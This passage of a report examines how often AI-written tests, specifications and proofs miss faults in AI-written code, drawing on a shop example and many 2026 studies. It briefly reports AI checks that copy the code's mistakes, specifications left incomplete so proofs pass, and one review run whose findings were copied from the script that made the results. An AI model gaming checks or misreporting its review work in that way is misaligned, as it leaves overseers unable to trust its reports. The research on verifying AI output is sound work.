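Exam questions may also make matching errors more likely, because question writers make the wrong options tempting. Specification writers aren't given a list of plausible misreadings, but an ambiguous requirement can have the same effect if one wrong interpretation is much more natural than the others.

Whether two wrong specifications agree also depends less on how many ways there are to write a wrong specification than on how many wrong outputs it can require. Two specifications of the shop's delivery charge could contain different mistakes, but if the charge can only be £0 or £4, they agree on any order that both get wrong. On such an input, a specification is closer to Gorbett and colleagues' true-or-false statements than to an open question. When the output is a long list or a precise number, two wrong specifications can differ in many more ways.

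Exams don't measure omissions, because the examiner chooses the questions and a model has to answer every one. Whoever writes a specification has to think of the questions too. Two models that would both answer correctly if asked about vouchers might both write specifications that never mention them.

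## When one AI model writes both the program and its check

The easiest way to get a check is to ask the model that wrote the program, but the model may misread the task the same way both times. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often such checks miss faults, and some show how much of the problem comes from the model seeing the code when it writes the check.

### One misreading in three places

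Suppose the shop also hires out tents, and its requirements document reads: "Charge for each day from the start date to the end date." The owner means to charge for both dates, so a hire from 1 June to 3 June costs three days. A model counts days the way hotels count nights, which leaves out the end date, and writes this Python code:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

def days_charged(start: date, end: date) -> int:
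    return (end - start).days

def postcondition(start: date, end: date, result: int) -> bool:
    return start + timedelta(days=result) == end
```

The first line loads Python's standard tools for dates and lengths of time. The line beginning `def days_charged` names the function and declares that it takes two dates and returns a whole number, or `int`. The line below subtracts one date from the other to get a length of time, and `.days` converts that into a number of days, which is 2 for this hire.

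The last two lines define a postcondition, a condition that the result must satisfy when the function finishes. This one requires the start date plus the result to equal the end date. The condition holds here, since 1 June plus 2 days is 3 June. But like the function, the postcondition doesn't count the end date, so a correct program would return 3 and fail this check. The postcondition still looks like a separate check because it uses addition where the function uses subtraction, and a proof tool could show that the function satisfies it for every pair of dates.

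The next table shows which checks would catch this misreading and three other mistakes the model could have made. The stricter type allows only whole numbers from zero upwards.

| Mistake in the function | Result for 1 to 3 June | `int` | Stricter type | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets `.days` | A length of time | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Subtracts the dates in the wrong order | −2 | Passes | Caught | Caught |
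| Writes `.seconds` instead of `.days` | 0 | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Leaves out the end date | 2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A still stricter type that requires at least 1 day could expose the misreading by accident, because the function charges for 0 days when a customer returns a tent on the day of hire. But 0 is a valid number of nights, so a model that is counting nights is unlikely to declare that type.

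Checks can also miss faults without any misreading. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. The specification's author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### Three reasons for the agreement

One model can put the same misreading into a program and its check in at least three ways. It may derive the expected answer from the code and copy a mistake that anyone could have made. It may settle on a reading early in the session, perhaps while planning, and keep to it even when it can't see the code. Or it may tend to misread the requirement in that way, so that a fresh session given only the requirement makes the same mistake.

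The remedies differ. Hiding the code prevents copying, and a fresh context also removes the earlier reasoning, but neither changes a disposition.

### Tests written with faulty code in view

Researchers can isolate copying by showing a model faulty code that somebody else wrote. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 318 faulty methods from 17 open-source Java projects, together with the developers' corrected versions. Eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote tests for the methods, and the researchers ran every test on both versions. They called a test misguided if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, because such a test checks for the wrong behaviour.

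When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided and 2.98% exposed the fault. When they saw the corrected code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% exposed the fault. Most of the other tests passed on both versions or failed on both. Developers don't have the corrected code when they need the tests, so Zhao and colleagues also tried other inputs.

| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Tests that exposed the fault | Methods whose fault at least one test exposed |
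|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| The code and the model's own description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| The description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| A description written after looking for mistakes, alone | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

The second row is the best baseline for measuring copying, because corrected code steers a model towards the right answer just as faulty code steers it towards the wrong one. Hiding the code cut the rate of misguided tests by more than half. The models still wrote some misguided tests from the method's name and the surrounding code alone, perhaps because the programmer's mistake was a natural one or because they had seen these public projects in training. They exposed faults in more methods with the code hidden than when they could read it.

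Having the model describe the method's purpose helped only if the researchers then removed the code. Telling the model to look for mistakes while leaving the code in view did not help, and 3.85% of the resulting tests were misguided. Two people read the descriptions that two of the models had written after looking for mistakes, and found that 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's preserved the fault in the code. Half of the methods whose Gemini description preserved the fault received a misguided test, compared with 7% of the others.

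Models that were better at exposing faults when they saw corrected code also tended to write more misguided tests when they saw faulty code (the correlation between the two rates was 0.72). Presumably, a model that is good at working out what code does will reproduce that behaviour more accurately in its tests, whether or not the behaviour is right.

### Tests for a model's own faults

People had written the faulty Java code, so the models could not have carried over their own misreadings. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on their own mistakes. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three collections of short Python problems. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the faulty program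 that failed the fewest tests for each task.

The model then wrote tests in a fresh session, from the task description, the faulty program or both. It also wrote tests in a session that already contained the request for the program and the faulty answer. Tests written in a fresh session from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the session that contained the faulty answer.

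In a fresh session, showing the model its faulty program alongside the description reduced detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Staying in the original session reduced it by 11.7 points according to the published average, or 12.7 according to the figures for individual models. Staying in the session therefore reduced detection no more than showing the code did, which suggests that copying is the main cause of the drop.

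However, the researchers had inserted the stored faulty program as the model's first answer, so the session did not include the reasoning that originally produced the fault. A session in real use might include that reasoning, and nobody appears to have measured its effect separately. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) suggests that incorrect code misleads models less when they wrote it themselves than when it came from another source, although the two sets of programs may have contained different kinds of fault.

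Tests written from the description alone often reached fewer faults than tests written with the code also in view, where reaching a fault means using an input on which the program gives a wrong output. They still detected more faults, because a test that reaches a fault detects it only if it expects the right answer. Seeing the code evidently led the models to expect wrong answers, so it produced shared misreadings more than omissions. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not solve this. On one collection, even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions alone detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

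Hiding the code is an easy but limited improvement. Tests written in the original session missed about 86% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone missed 75%, so hiding the code prevented about one miss in eight. Neither figure is a typical miss rate, because Konstantinou and colleagues selected faults that were hard to detect. The remaining misses include both omissions and misreadings that the model would repeat in any session, and the experiment cannot separate them.

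### Giving the tester a written rule

A clear statement of the right behaviour might keep the code from misleading a tester. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) used eight small Python functions with short descriptions that left out edge cases, such as splitting money among zero people. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts of every function, and 30 of the 48 drafts were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests without seeing the drafts.

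The model's tests detected 18 of the 30 faulty drafts when it had the short description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. They detected 27 when it had the full specification as a paragraph, and all 30 when it had the specification as a list of rules, with one test per rule. They detected only two when the model was asked to plan them without the specification.

Haeri and Ghelichi also repeated the test writing for 24 faulty drafts, this time letting the tester see the code. Detection fell from seven drafts to none when the tester didn't have the written rules, but stayed at all 24 when it did. This comparison isolates the effect of copying from the code, and it suggests that a tester is much less likely to copy a mistake when a written rule contradicts it.

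But people had written those rules and included information that the programmer had never received. Most of the benefit therefore came from filling gaps in the description. On 24 public problems with complete descriptions, five models produced 22 faulty programs in 360 attempts, and the rules did not help. Tests based on the rules detected 13 of the 22, and tests without them detected 14.

The benefit also shrank when Sonnet 4.6 had to derive the rules from the short description. Tests based on its rules detected only 47% of the faulty drafts. For example, the human-written rules for a function that restricts a number to a range required an error if the lower limit was above the upper one. The model's rules covered equal limits but not reversed ones. When Haeri and Ghelichi told the model to concentrate on errors and boundaries, detection rose to 100%, but the tests also rejected 33% of the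 correct drafts because some of the new rules were wrong.

In that part of the study, the same tester detected every faulty draft when it had no rules, so the model's first list of rules made its tests worse. Because there was one test per rule, the tests missed whatever the list left out. In the main experiment, which used a different service to run the model, the tester detected only 18 of 30 faulty drafts without rules, so these small comparisons are not very stable.

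### Proofs against a model's own specification

A proof covers only the properties in its specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's own specification covers the whole requirement. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 were given the same 400 problems, 100 in each of four programming languages. Each model wrote a formal specification and then a program to satisfy it. The specification was frozen at that point, so the model could not weaken it to make the proof easier.

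A proof tool checked each program against its specification, and an automatic procedure compared the specification with a hidden, human-written list of the problem's obligations. On average, the tools proved 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% were proved against a specification that covered every obligation. About 38% of the proved programs were therefore proved against a specification that left out part of the requirement.

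The results varied widely by language. This table adds up the published counts for the four models.

| Language | Programs proved, out of 400 | Proved with a complete specification | Share of proofs that left something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 225 | 67 | 70% |
| Java | 326 | 188 | 42% |
| Rust | 287 | 196 | 32% |
| Python | 298 | 252 | 15% |

In one Python problem, the function had to return one value if a condition was true and another if it was false. Claude Sonnet 5 specified only the true case, so a program that always returned the first value would also have satisfied the specification.

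The 38% is the share of proofs that do not establish the full requirement. The share of proved programs that are faulty could be much lower, since a program can be correct even when its specification is incomplete. Qian and colleagues did not test the programs separately, and some of the obligations concerned details that the written requirement had left implicit.

Repairing programs until their proofs succeed does little to make their specifications complete. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repairs increased the number of proved programs from 34 to 60, but the number with complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11. Having the models list the requirement's constraints before writing the specification improved coverage but made the proofs harder. With both changes, 75.7% of programs were proved and 49.1% were proved with a complete specification, so about a third of the proved programs still had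 incomplete specifications.

This experiment measures the combined effect of all three causes and ordinary omissions, and cannot separate them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has the same limitation. The models in that study saw both the requirement and an incorrect program, and they wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In the other cases, the specification was wrong, too weak or unusable, or the code had misled the model.

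### Too weak or too strong

A specification is too strong if it rejects correct behaviour and too weak if it accepts incorrect behaviour. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write specifications from the descriptions of 2,347 programming problems, without any code to copy. They ran each specification on an average of 98 valid cases and 117 invalid ones. A single wrong verdict counted against a specification, which could be both too strong and too weak.

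| Model | Too strong | Too weak | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 18% | 38% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 45% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15% | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 46% | 42% |

Weak specifications were the more common problem, though some of the invalid cases were malformed inputs that a developer might not care about. On 500 issues from real software projects, the best model got 20.2% of its specifications right. Many of the failures were technical, such as a specification that could not find the code it needed.

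*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in specifications that Claude wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Most of the faults in these specifications were missing constraints. If omissions are this common, many faults will pass a model's check even when the model understands the requirement.

A model does not always make the same mistakes in a program and its specification. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct programs for 91.3% of the problems in CodeSpecBench, but its specifications passed every case for only 41.8%. In one example from the study, a correct program replaced each full stop in an internet address with "[.]", but the specification required the result to contain no full stops, so it would reject the correct program. The two percentages do not show how often a faulty program and a faulty specification agree.

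### What is known about types

No published experiment appears to measure how often a model makes the same mistake in a program and in the types it writes for that program. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025), four models added types to 6,000 pieces of existing code. A type checker found no conflicts in about 89% of cases for three of the models and 66% for the fourth. These percentages measure whether the types agree with the code, so a type copied from faulty code counts as a success.

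Ordinary types do catch many mistakes. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that failed type checks caused 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by open models. Such mistakes, like forgetting `.days` in the tent example, stop a program from compiling.

The findings on tests probably apply to types in one respect, because a model that infers a type from faulty code is likely to copy whatever the code does. Very detailed types are in effect specifications, so they should have the same omissions. An ordinary type such as `int` is so general that most misreadings don't affect it, since the model would have declared the same type if it had understood the rule. The percentages for tests and specifications don't show how often types miss a fault.

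### The same mistake in every session

To isolate a model's disposition to misread a requirement, a researcher would open many fresh sessions, give each one only that requirement, and count how often the programs and checks share a misreading. Konstantinou and colleagues came closest to this design by using tests written from the description alone, but they did not sort the missed faults by cause.

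In a small experiment, Zietsman (2026) planted one fault in each of five functions based on specialist rules, then had several AI tools review each function five times without a specification. One function set the fuel that aircraft must keep in reserve, and its fault swapped the figures for jet and piston aircraft. In all five sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code.

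Claude repeated the same false rule in separate sessions, which suggests a disposition to make that error, although it could see the code each time and the code may have prompted the answer. It found the faults in three of the other functions every time, so it was not simply accepting whatever it read. Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules, so the experiment cannot show how common such cases are.

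On the exam questions described earlier, errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80. Those answers did not depend on visible code or an earlier session, so a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes must come largely from the model itself and the question, and a fresh session would not remove it.

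## When a second instance or a second model writes the check

A developer who doesn't want the session that wrote a program to write its check too can open a fresh session of the same model or use another company's model. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (October 2026), Sion and April compared both options with the original session's tests of its own program. They preregistered two hypotheses: that a fresh session would detect more seeded faults than the original session's tests, and that verifiers from two companies would differ.

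### Three services and 46 seeded faults

The programs were three small Python services. One stored documents and took payments, one booked rooms and one lent out equipment. Each had a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few tests visible to the builder and a larger hidden set. Sion and April wrote the document service and its 14 faults. They had Mistral Medium 3.5 write the booking service and its 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus write the loans service and its 15, so that they would not rely only on faults they had invented. Each fault was a small edit to the reference program that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

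Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, wrote a program and tests for each service and had up to five rounds to revise them. A verifier then wrote more tests in a fresh session. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, which the researchers froze. It then read the program and could add tests, using up to six small changes to the program that its tests had failed to detect. The verifier was Claude Sonnet 5.5 in one condition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in another. In two further conditions, Claude did only one of the two verification stages.

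Five runs on each service gave every kind of test suite 230 chances to detect a fault.

| Author of the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average | Detected out of 230, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 196 |
| Fresh Claude, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 216 |
| Fresh Claude, program in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 219 |
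| Fresh Claude, both stages | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 221 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 200 |

With both stages, the fresh Claude session detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, one less often and the other 34 equally often. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about six times in 1,000. The fresh Claude session also detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did and none less often. On the loans service, all the Claude test suites detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so that service could not show any benefit from a fresh session.

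The last column exists because Sion and April found a defect in their own software after the runs. In Python, a programmer can write one test function and attach a table of inputs to it. The software called these functions without inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference program. The software had marked 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid, 282 of them only because of this defect.

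Only tests that passed on the reference program counted towards detection, so the defect had hidden some of the verifiers' successes. Sion and April reran the same tests correctly. The fresh Claude session now beat the builder on 11 faults and GPT-5.5 on 10, and did not lose to either on any fault.

The defect had a larger effect on false alarms. All the final programs were correct, but a rule that blocked release whenever a verifier's test failed would have stopped 14 of the 15 that Claude had tested in both stages. After the rescoring, it would still have stopped eight. Only 0.7% of Claude's tests in that condition were genuinely wrong, but one wrong test in a large suite is enough to block a correct program. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open.

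### A gain from filling omissions

The builder's programs were correct, so every fault its tests missed was in behaviour it had implemented properly. For example, a customer's device can attach a key to a payment so that the service does not charge twice if the connection drops and the device resends the payment. The specification tied each key to the user. The builder followed this in every run but never tested it. One seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, and another tied the marker that records a user's place in a long list to the session. The builder's tests detected these two faults in none of ten opportunities, while the fresh Claude session detected them in six.

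These gaps are omissions. The experiment could not reveal a shared misreading, because the builder never misread the specification. In terms of Ghanem's miss-rate ratio, the experiment measured how often a check misses seeded faults but not how often it misses the author's own. It therefore shows that a second session covers more things in its tests, but not whether it interprets requirements differently.

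Some of the gain may also have come from extra work. The verifier had a whole session for testing and, in its second stage, a list of changes that its tests had missed. No condition gave the builder another round of test writing in its original session. The session that saw only the specification is the fairest comparison because it received no such list. It added 20 detections after the rescoring, compared with 25 for both stages.

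The comparison between companies is weaker, because Sion and April tested only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as Claude, so it may have tested less thoroughly. An equally able model from another company might have detected more faults than the fresh Claude session, or different ones.

### Checking programs that are really wrong

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested for faults that models make and fail to notice. The researchers gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long series of requests on real open-source projects. For each agent, they took 109 submissions that had failed hidden tests and paired each with a correct submission by the same agent for the same request. All ten models then judged these 2,180 submissions without knowing which agent had written them.

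The ten models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong submissions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Choosing a reviewer from another company could therefore change how often the reviewer rejects submissions without making its rejections much more accurate.

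Most of these faults had probably escaped the author's own tests, which makes them harder to find than average. For nine of the ten agents, the most common cause of failure was breaking something the request had not asked them to change. A reviewer who focuses on the request could overlook such breakage without misunderstanding anything, so even here many of the misses may be omissions.

A cleaner comparison is to have the same faulty programs reviewed by the model that wrote them and by a different model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned a final program. The results below come from the published counts.

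| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 failed to repair 12 of its own faulty drafts, and Claude failed to repair seven of the same drafts. GPT-5.5 may tend to repeat its own mistakes, or Claude may be better at these problems. Working alone, Claude had solved 106 of them and GPT-5.5 had solved 83. When Claude wrote the drafts, GPT-5.5 repaired no more faults than Claude did and broke four times as many correct programs. Claude's ten faulty drafts are too few to rule out a difference between the reviewers, but in this experiment a reviewer from another company helped only when it was the stronger model.

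### Accepting a specification only when two agree

A developer can compare two specifications, as Ramamoorthy's group did in 1981, instead of checking a program. The comparison exposes an omission unless both authors leave out the same thing.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, turned this into an acceptance rule for specifications that one model writes several times. A simpler rule is to collect many specifications and accept the one that the model produces most often, but the researchers give an example in which this fails. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such drop. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications. In words, the commonest one and the correct one were:

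- **Commonest, 8 of 30:** the answer is −1, or it is the position of the last drop.
- **Correct, 5 of 30:** the answer is −1 and the list has no drop, or it is the position of the last drop.

The most common specification allows −1 as the answer for every list. In the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the only drop is at the second number, which is position 1 counting from 0, so the answer should be 1. A program that searches backwards but stops one step too early returns −1, which this specification accepts.

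Comparing two of the 30 would not be much safer. There are 30 × 29 = 870 ways to draw two specifications in order. In 56 (8 × 7) of them, both are the most common wrong specification, and in 20 (5 × 4), both are correct. A pair is therefore 2.8 times as likely to match on this wrong specification as on the correct one.

### Two notations for one task

Dai and colleagues try to make such repeated mistakes less likely by having the model write in two notations designed for the task. The model first writes ten draft specifications. Software then cuts the drafts into fragments and turns these into the building blocks of the two notations. Both notations can express every draft, but they divide it up differently.

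In one notation, the wrong specification above might be a chain of three blocks, one of which means "there is a drop here, and ..." and leaves a space for the rest. The other notation might have one block for "there is a drop here", one for "no later position has a drop" and one that joins any two statements with "and". The same specification then needs four blocks and has a branch. The model can't convert one version to the other by replacing each block with its counterpart, so it has to work out the structure again.

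The model writes ten specifications in each notation. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then looks for equivalent specifications across the two notations. Dai and colleagues accept only specifications with such a match. In the example, this rule accepted the correct specification.

The evaluation used 161 short programming tasks from the HumanEval+ benchmark and 175 harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The models were GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, with Qwen3.6-Flash run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A specification counted as correct if it rejected no known correct output and rejected every faulty program in a test collection. The solver also had to confirm at least 80% of the correct outputs, because it sometimes ran out of time. The table averages the published results over the three model settings.

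| | HumanEval+, voting | HumanEval+, two notations | LiveCodeBench, voting | LiveCodeBench, two notations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted specification | 73% | 30% | 49% | 9% |
| Correct share of accepted specifications, averaged over those tasks | 37% | 58% | 23% | 48% |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough count of the specifications a developer would receive per 100 tasks. On HumanEval+, voting gives about 27 correct specifications and 46 incorrect ones, while the two notations give about 17 correct and 13 incorrect. On LiveCodeBench, voting gives about 11 correct and 38 incorrect, while the two notations give about 4 correct and 5 incorrect. Using two notations loses some correct specifications but removes many more incorrect ones, which suits a developer for whom a wrong specification does more harm than a missing one. The models also limited the results, since their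 first drafts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

Many of the remaining bad specifications would cause false alarms instead of hiding faults. With Qwen on the contest problems, every accepted specification that passed the test on correct outputs also rejected all the faulty programs. The other accepted specifications either rejected a correct output or took the solver too long.

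### How often two wrong specifications are identical

Dai and colleagues also counted how often two wrong specifications for the same task were logically equivalent. When the model wrote both in the ordinary notation, 25.2% of wrong pairs were equivalent on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. With one specification in each special notation, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%, reductions of 13% and 43%. The special notations prevented some repeated mistakes, but on HumanEval+ most of the overlap remained. The specifications in both notations came from the same drafts, and most wrong acceptances occurred when none of the drafts was correct.

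These percentages are lower than the rough estimate of one third from the exam results for joint mistakes in specifications. But they count only pairs that agree on every possible input. Two specifications with different mistakes can still accept the same faulty program, so a program and its check could share a wrong output more often than these percentages suggest.

Using two notations was not enough by itself. When the researchers split the drafts at random and built one notation from each half, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by an average of 15%, or by 34.5% when every task counted equally. Knight and Leveson's objection to one author writing in several notations still applies if a model always misreads the requirement in the same way. But a model often writes different specifications when asked repeatedly, and the notation can change which one it writes most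 often, so the method can help with a mistake the model makes only some of the time.

### When disagreement comes from the requirement

Another HumanEval+ task is to check whether one word contains a second word or any rotation of it. The rotations of "abc" include "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't specify the result when the second word is empty. The answer could be yes, because every word contains the empty word, or no, because there is nothing to look for.

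Qwen wrote 22 usable specifications in the ordinary notation. Thirteen belonged to one group, which returned yes for the empty word, and two belonged to another, which returned no. A vote would have chosen yes and hidden the disagreement. In one of the special notations, eight of ten specifications returned no, while in the other all ten returned yes. A developer who saw only one of these sets would probably think the matter was clear, but comparing them shows that someone needs to decide how to treat the empty word.

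The benchmark's own program returns yes, but the task description doesn't require that. The right answer depends on the purpose of the function. If a shop used it to search its catalogue, only the owner could decide whether an empty search should show every product or none.

Most refusals do not point to such a question. Dai and colleagues analysed 216 failures of their method. Only 13.9% were cases in which the solver had proved that every pair of specifications differed. Other failures came from invalid specifications, solver timeouts or wrong acceptances. Even a proven difference may result from an ordinary mistake by the model.

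A model can also report ambiguities directly. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in their document service. When Claude saw only the specification, it asked in four of five runs whether the rule about ignoring capitalization applied to letters outside the basic English alphabet. In three runs it asked whether an empty payment key was valid. The builder never raised either point, and neither did the verifier that could see the program, perhaps because the program already contained an answer. GPT-5.5 also started from the specification alone but never raised them. No model asked whether an administrator could read every document.

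### Two models and one requirement

No published study appears to count how often two different models make the identical mistake when they separately write specifications or types for the same requirement. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which models turned the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as a minimum age, into code in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. One model wrote a specification of who was eligible, and a second wrote a program to decide eligibility. Dafny then checked whether the two always gave the same answer.

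In an early version of the experiment, both models received the same list of limits, which a previous step had extracted from the text. Dafny confirmed agreement on the first attempt in 50 of 52 trials, but the models had almost nothing left to interpret. In the main experiment, each model read the text itself, and agreement was much lower.

| Specification by | Program by | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One left something out |
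|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

Mixed pairs agreed less often than two sessions of one model, but this does not show that they shared fewer mistakes. Maji had no answer key, so the agreements include both correct readings and identical wrong ones. The specification prompt required a literal reading of the text, while the program prompt required inferring what the doctors intended, so reversing the models also changed which prompt each received. All the models came from OpenAI, so the experiment does not compare models from different companies. In one of the 13 agreements between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano in the third row, the program called the specification and returned its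 answer.

Agreement also fell as the specifications got longer. Two sessions of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 79% of trials with one to three limits, 53% of those with four to seven and 15% of those with eight or more. A developer who accepted only complete matches would therefore have very few long specifications. Comparing them one requirement at a time would let the developer keep the parts that agree and see where the others differ.

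Even good specifications may not match. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compares specifications by people and models on 29 problems, and only nine pairs were provably equivalent. GPT-5 wrote 25 valid specifications and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 24, but they had only eight in common. The two models evidently succeeded on different problems, but these counts don't show whether their failures matched.

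Dai and colleagues' method could be used to test whether a second model protects against shared misreadings. They had two models write specifications for the same tasks but compared each model's specifications only with others from the same model. A researcher could pair the wrong specifications across models in the same way and count how many pairs are equivalent. If the share were much lower than for pairs from one model, using a second model would give real protection.

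### A new prompt, a fresh context or another model

Ghanem lists six things an author and a checker can share: training data, the underlying model, a company's further training, tools and context, the checking method, and the standard the check relies on. Using a checker from another company changes only the further training and part of the underlying model, and a developer's other options remove different parts of the overlap.

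| Way to separate the authors | What it changes | What the authors still share |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The wording, or the form of the answer | The model, and any earlier conversation left in view |
| Fresh context | The earlier conversation, and the code if the developer withholds it | The model and the requirement |
| Another model | The model and its company's training | Public training data, the requirement, and the code if the developer supplies it |

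**A new prompt** has the weakest support. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, rewording the request barely changed which programs failed together. The special notations that Dai and colleagues use, which are also a kind of prompt, reduced identical mistakes but require custom software and a solver. Forcing a model to build its answer differently seems to prevent more shared mistakes than asking it to be original.

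A fresh context helps most when the second author works from the requirement without seeing the code, as Konstantinou and colleagues found for tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* shows the danger of leaving the code in view. Specifications that wrongly accepted a faulty program had usually followed the program's mistake rather than left something out, as did 82% of such specifications by GPT-5.5.

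The benefit of having a fresh session review the finished work is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song excluded one run because most of its supposed review findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. Cuadron and Gupta likewise found that restarting an agent on its own faulty code did not help unless somebody told it that the code had failed.

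In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same 30 items, a second model found partly different errors. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. But much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 items that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, which is not significantly different from the mixed pair's 56.6%. The 56.7% was also the best result from several possible pairings of runs, and the lowest was 44.7%.

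On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the planted errors that either one found. For a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session, the overlap was 46%. Because the errors were planted, these figures do not measure whether GPT-5.4 would notice a requirement that Claude had misread.

Strong models also fail on some of the same tasks. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, all ten agents failed to complete the same 16% of the series of requests on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have been expected to fail on fewer than one series. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make matching mistakes.

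A developer can combine these options, since a second model normally starts in a fresh context. Giving a fresh session the requirement but not the code is an easy first step, and there is evidence that it reduces both copying and omissions. Using another company's model for that session makes most sense when that model is at least as good at checking. A developer can test this by seeding the same faults for both models and comparing which ones their tests detect, although this does not measure which model would misread the requirement.
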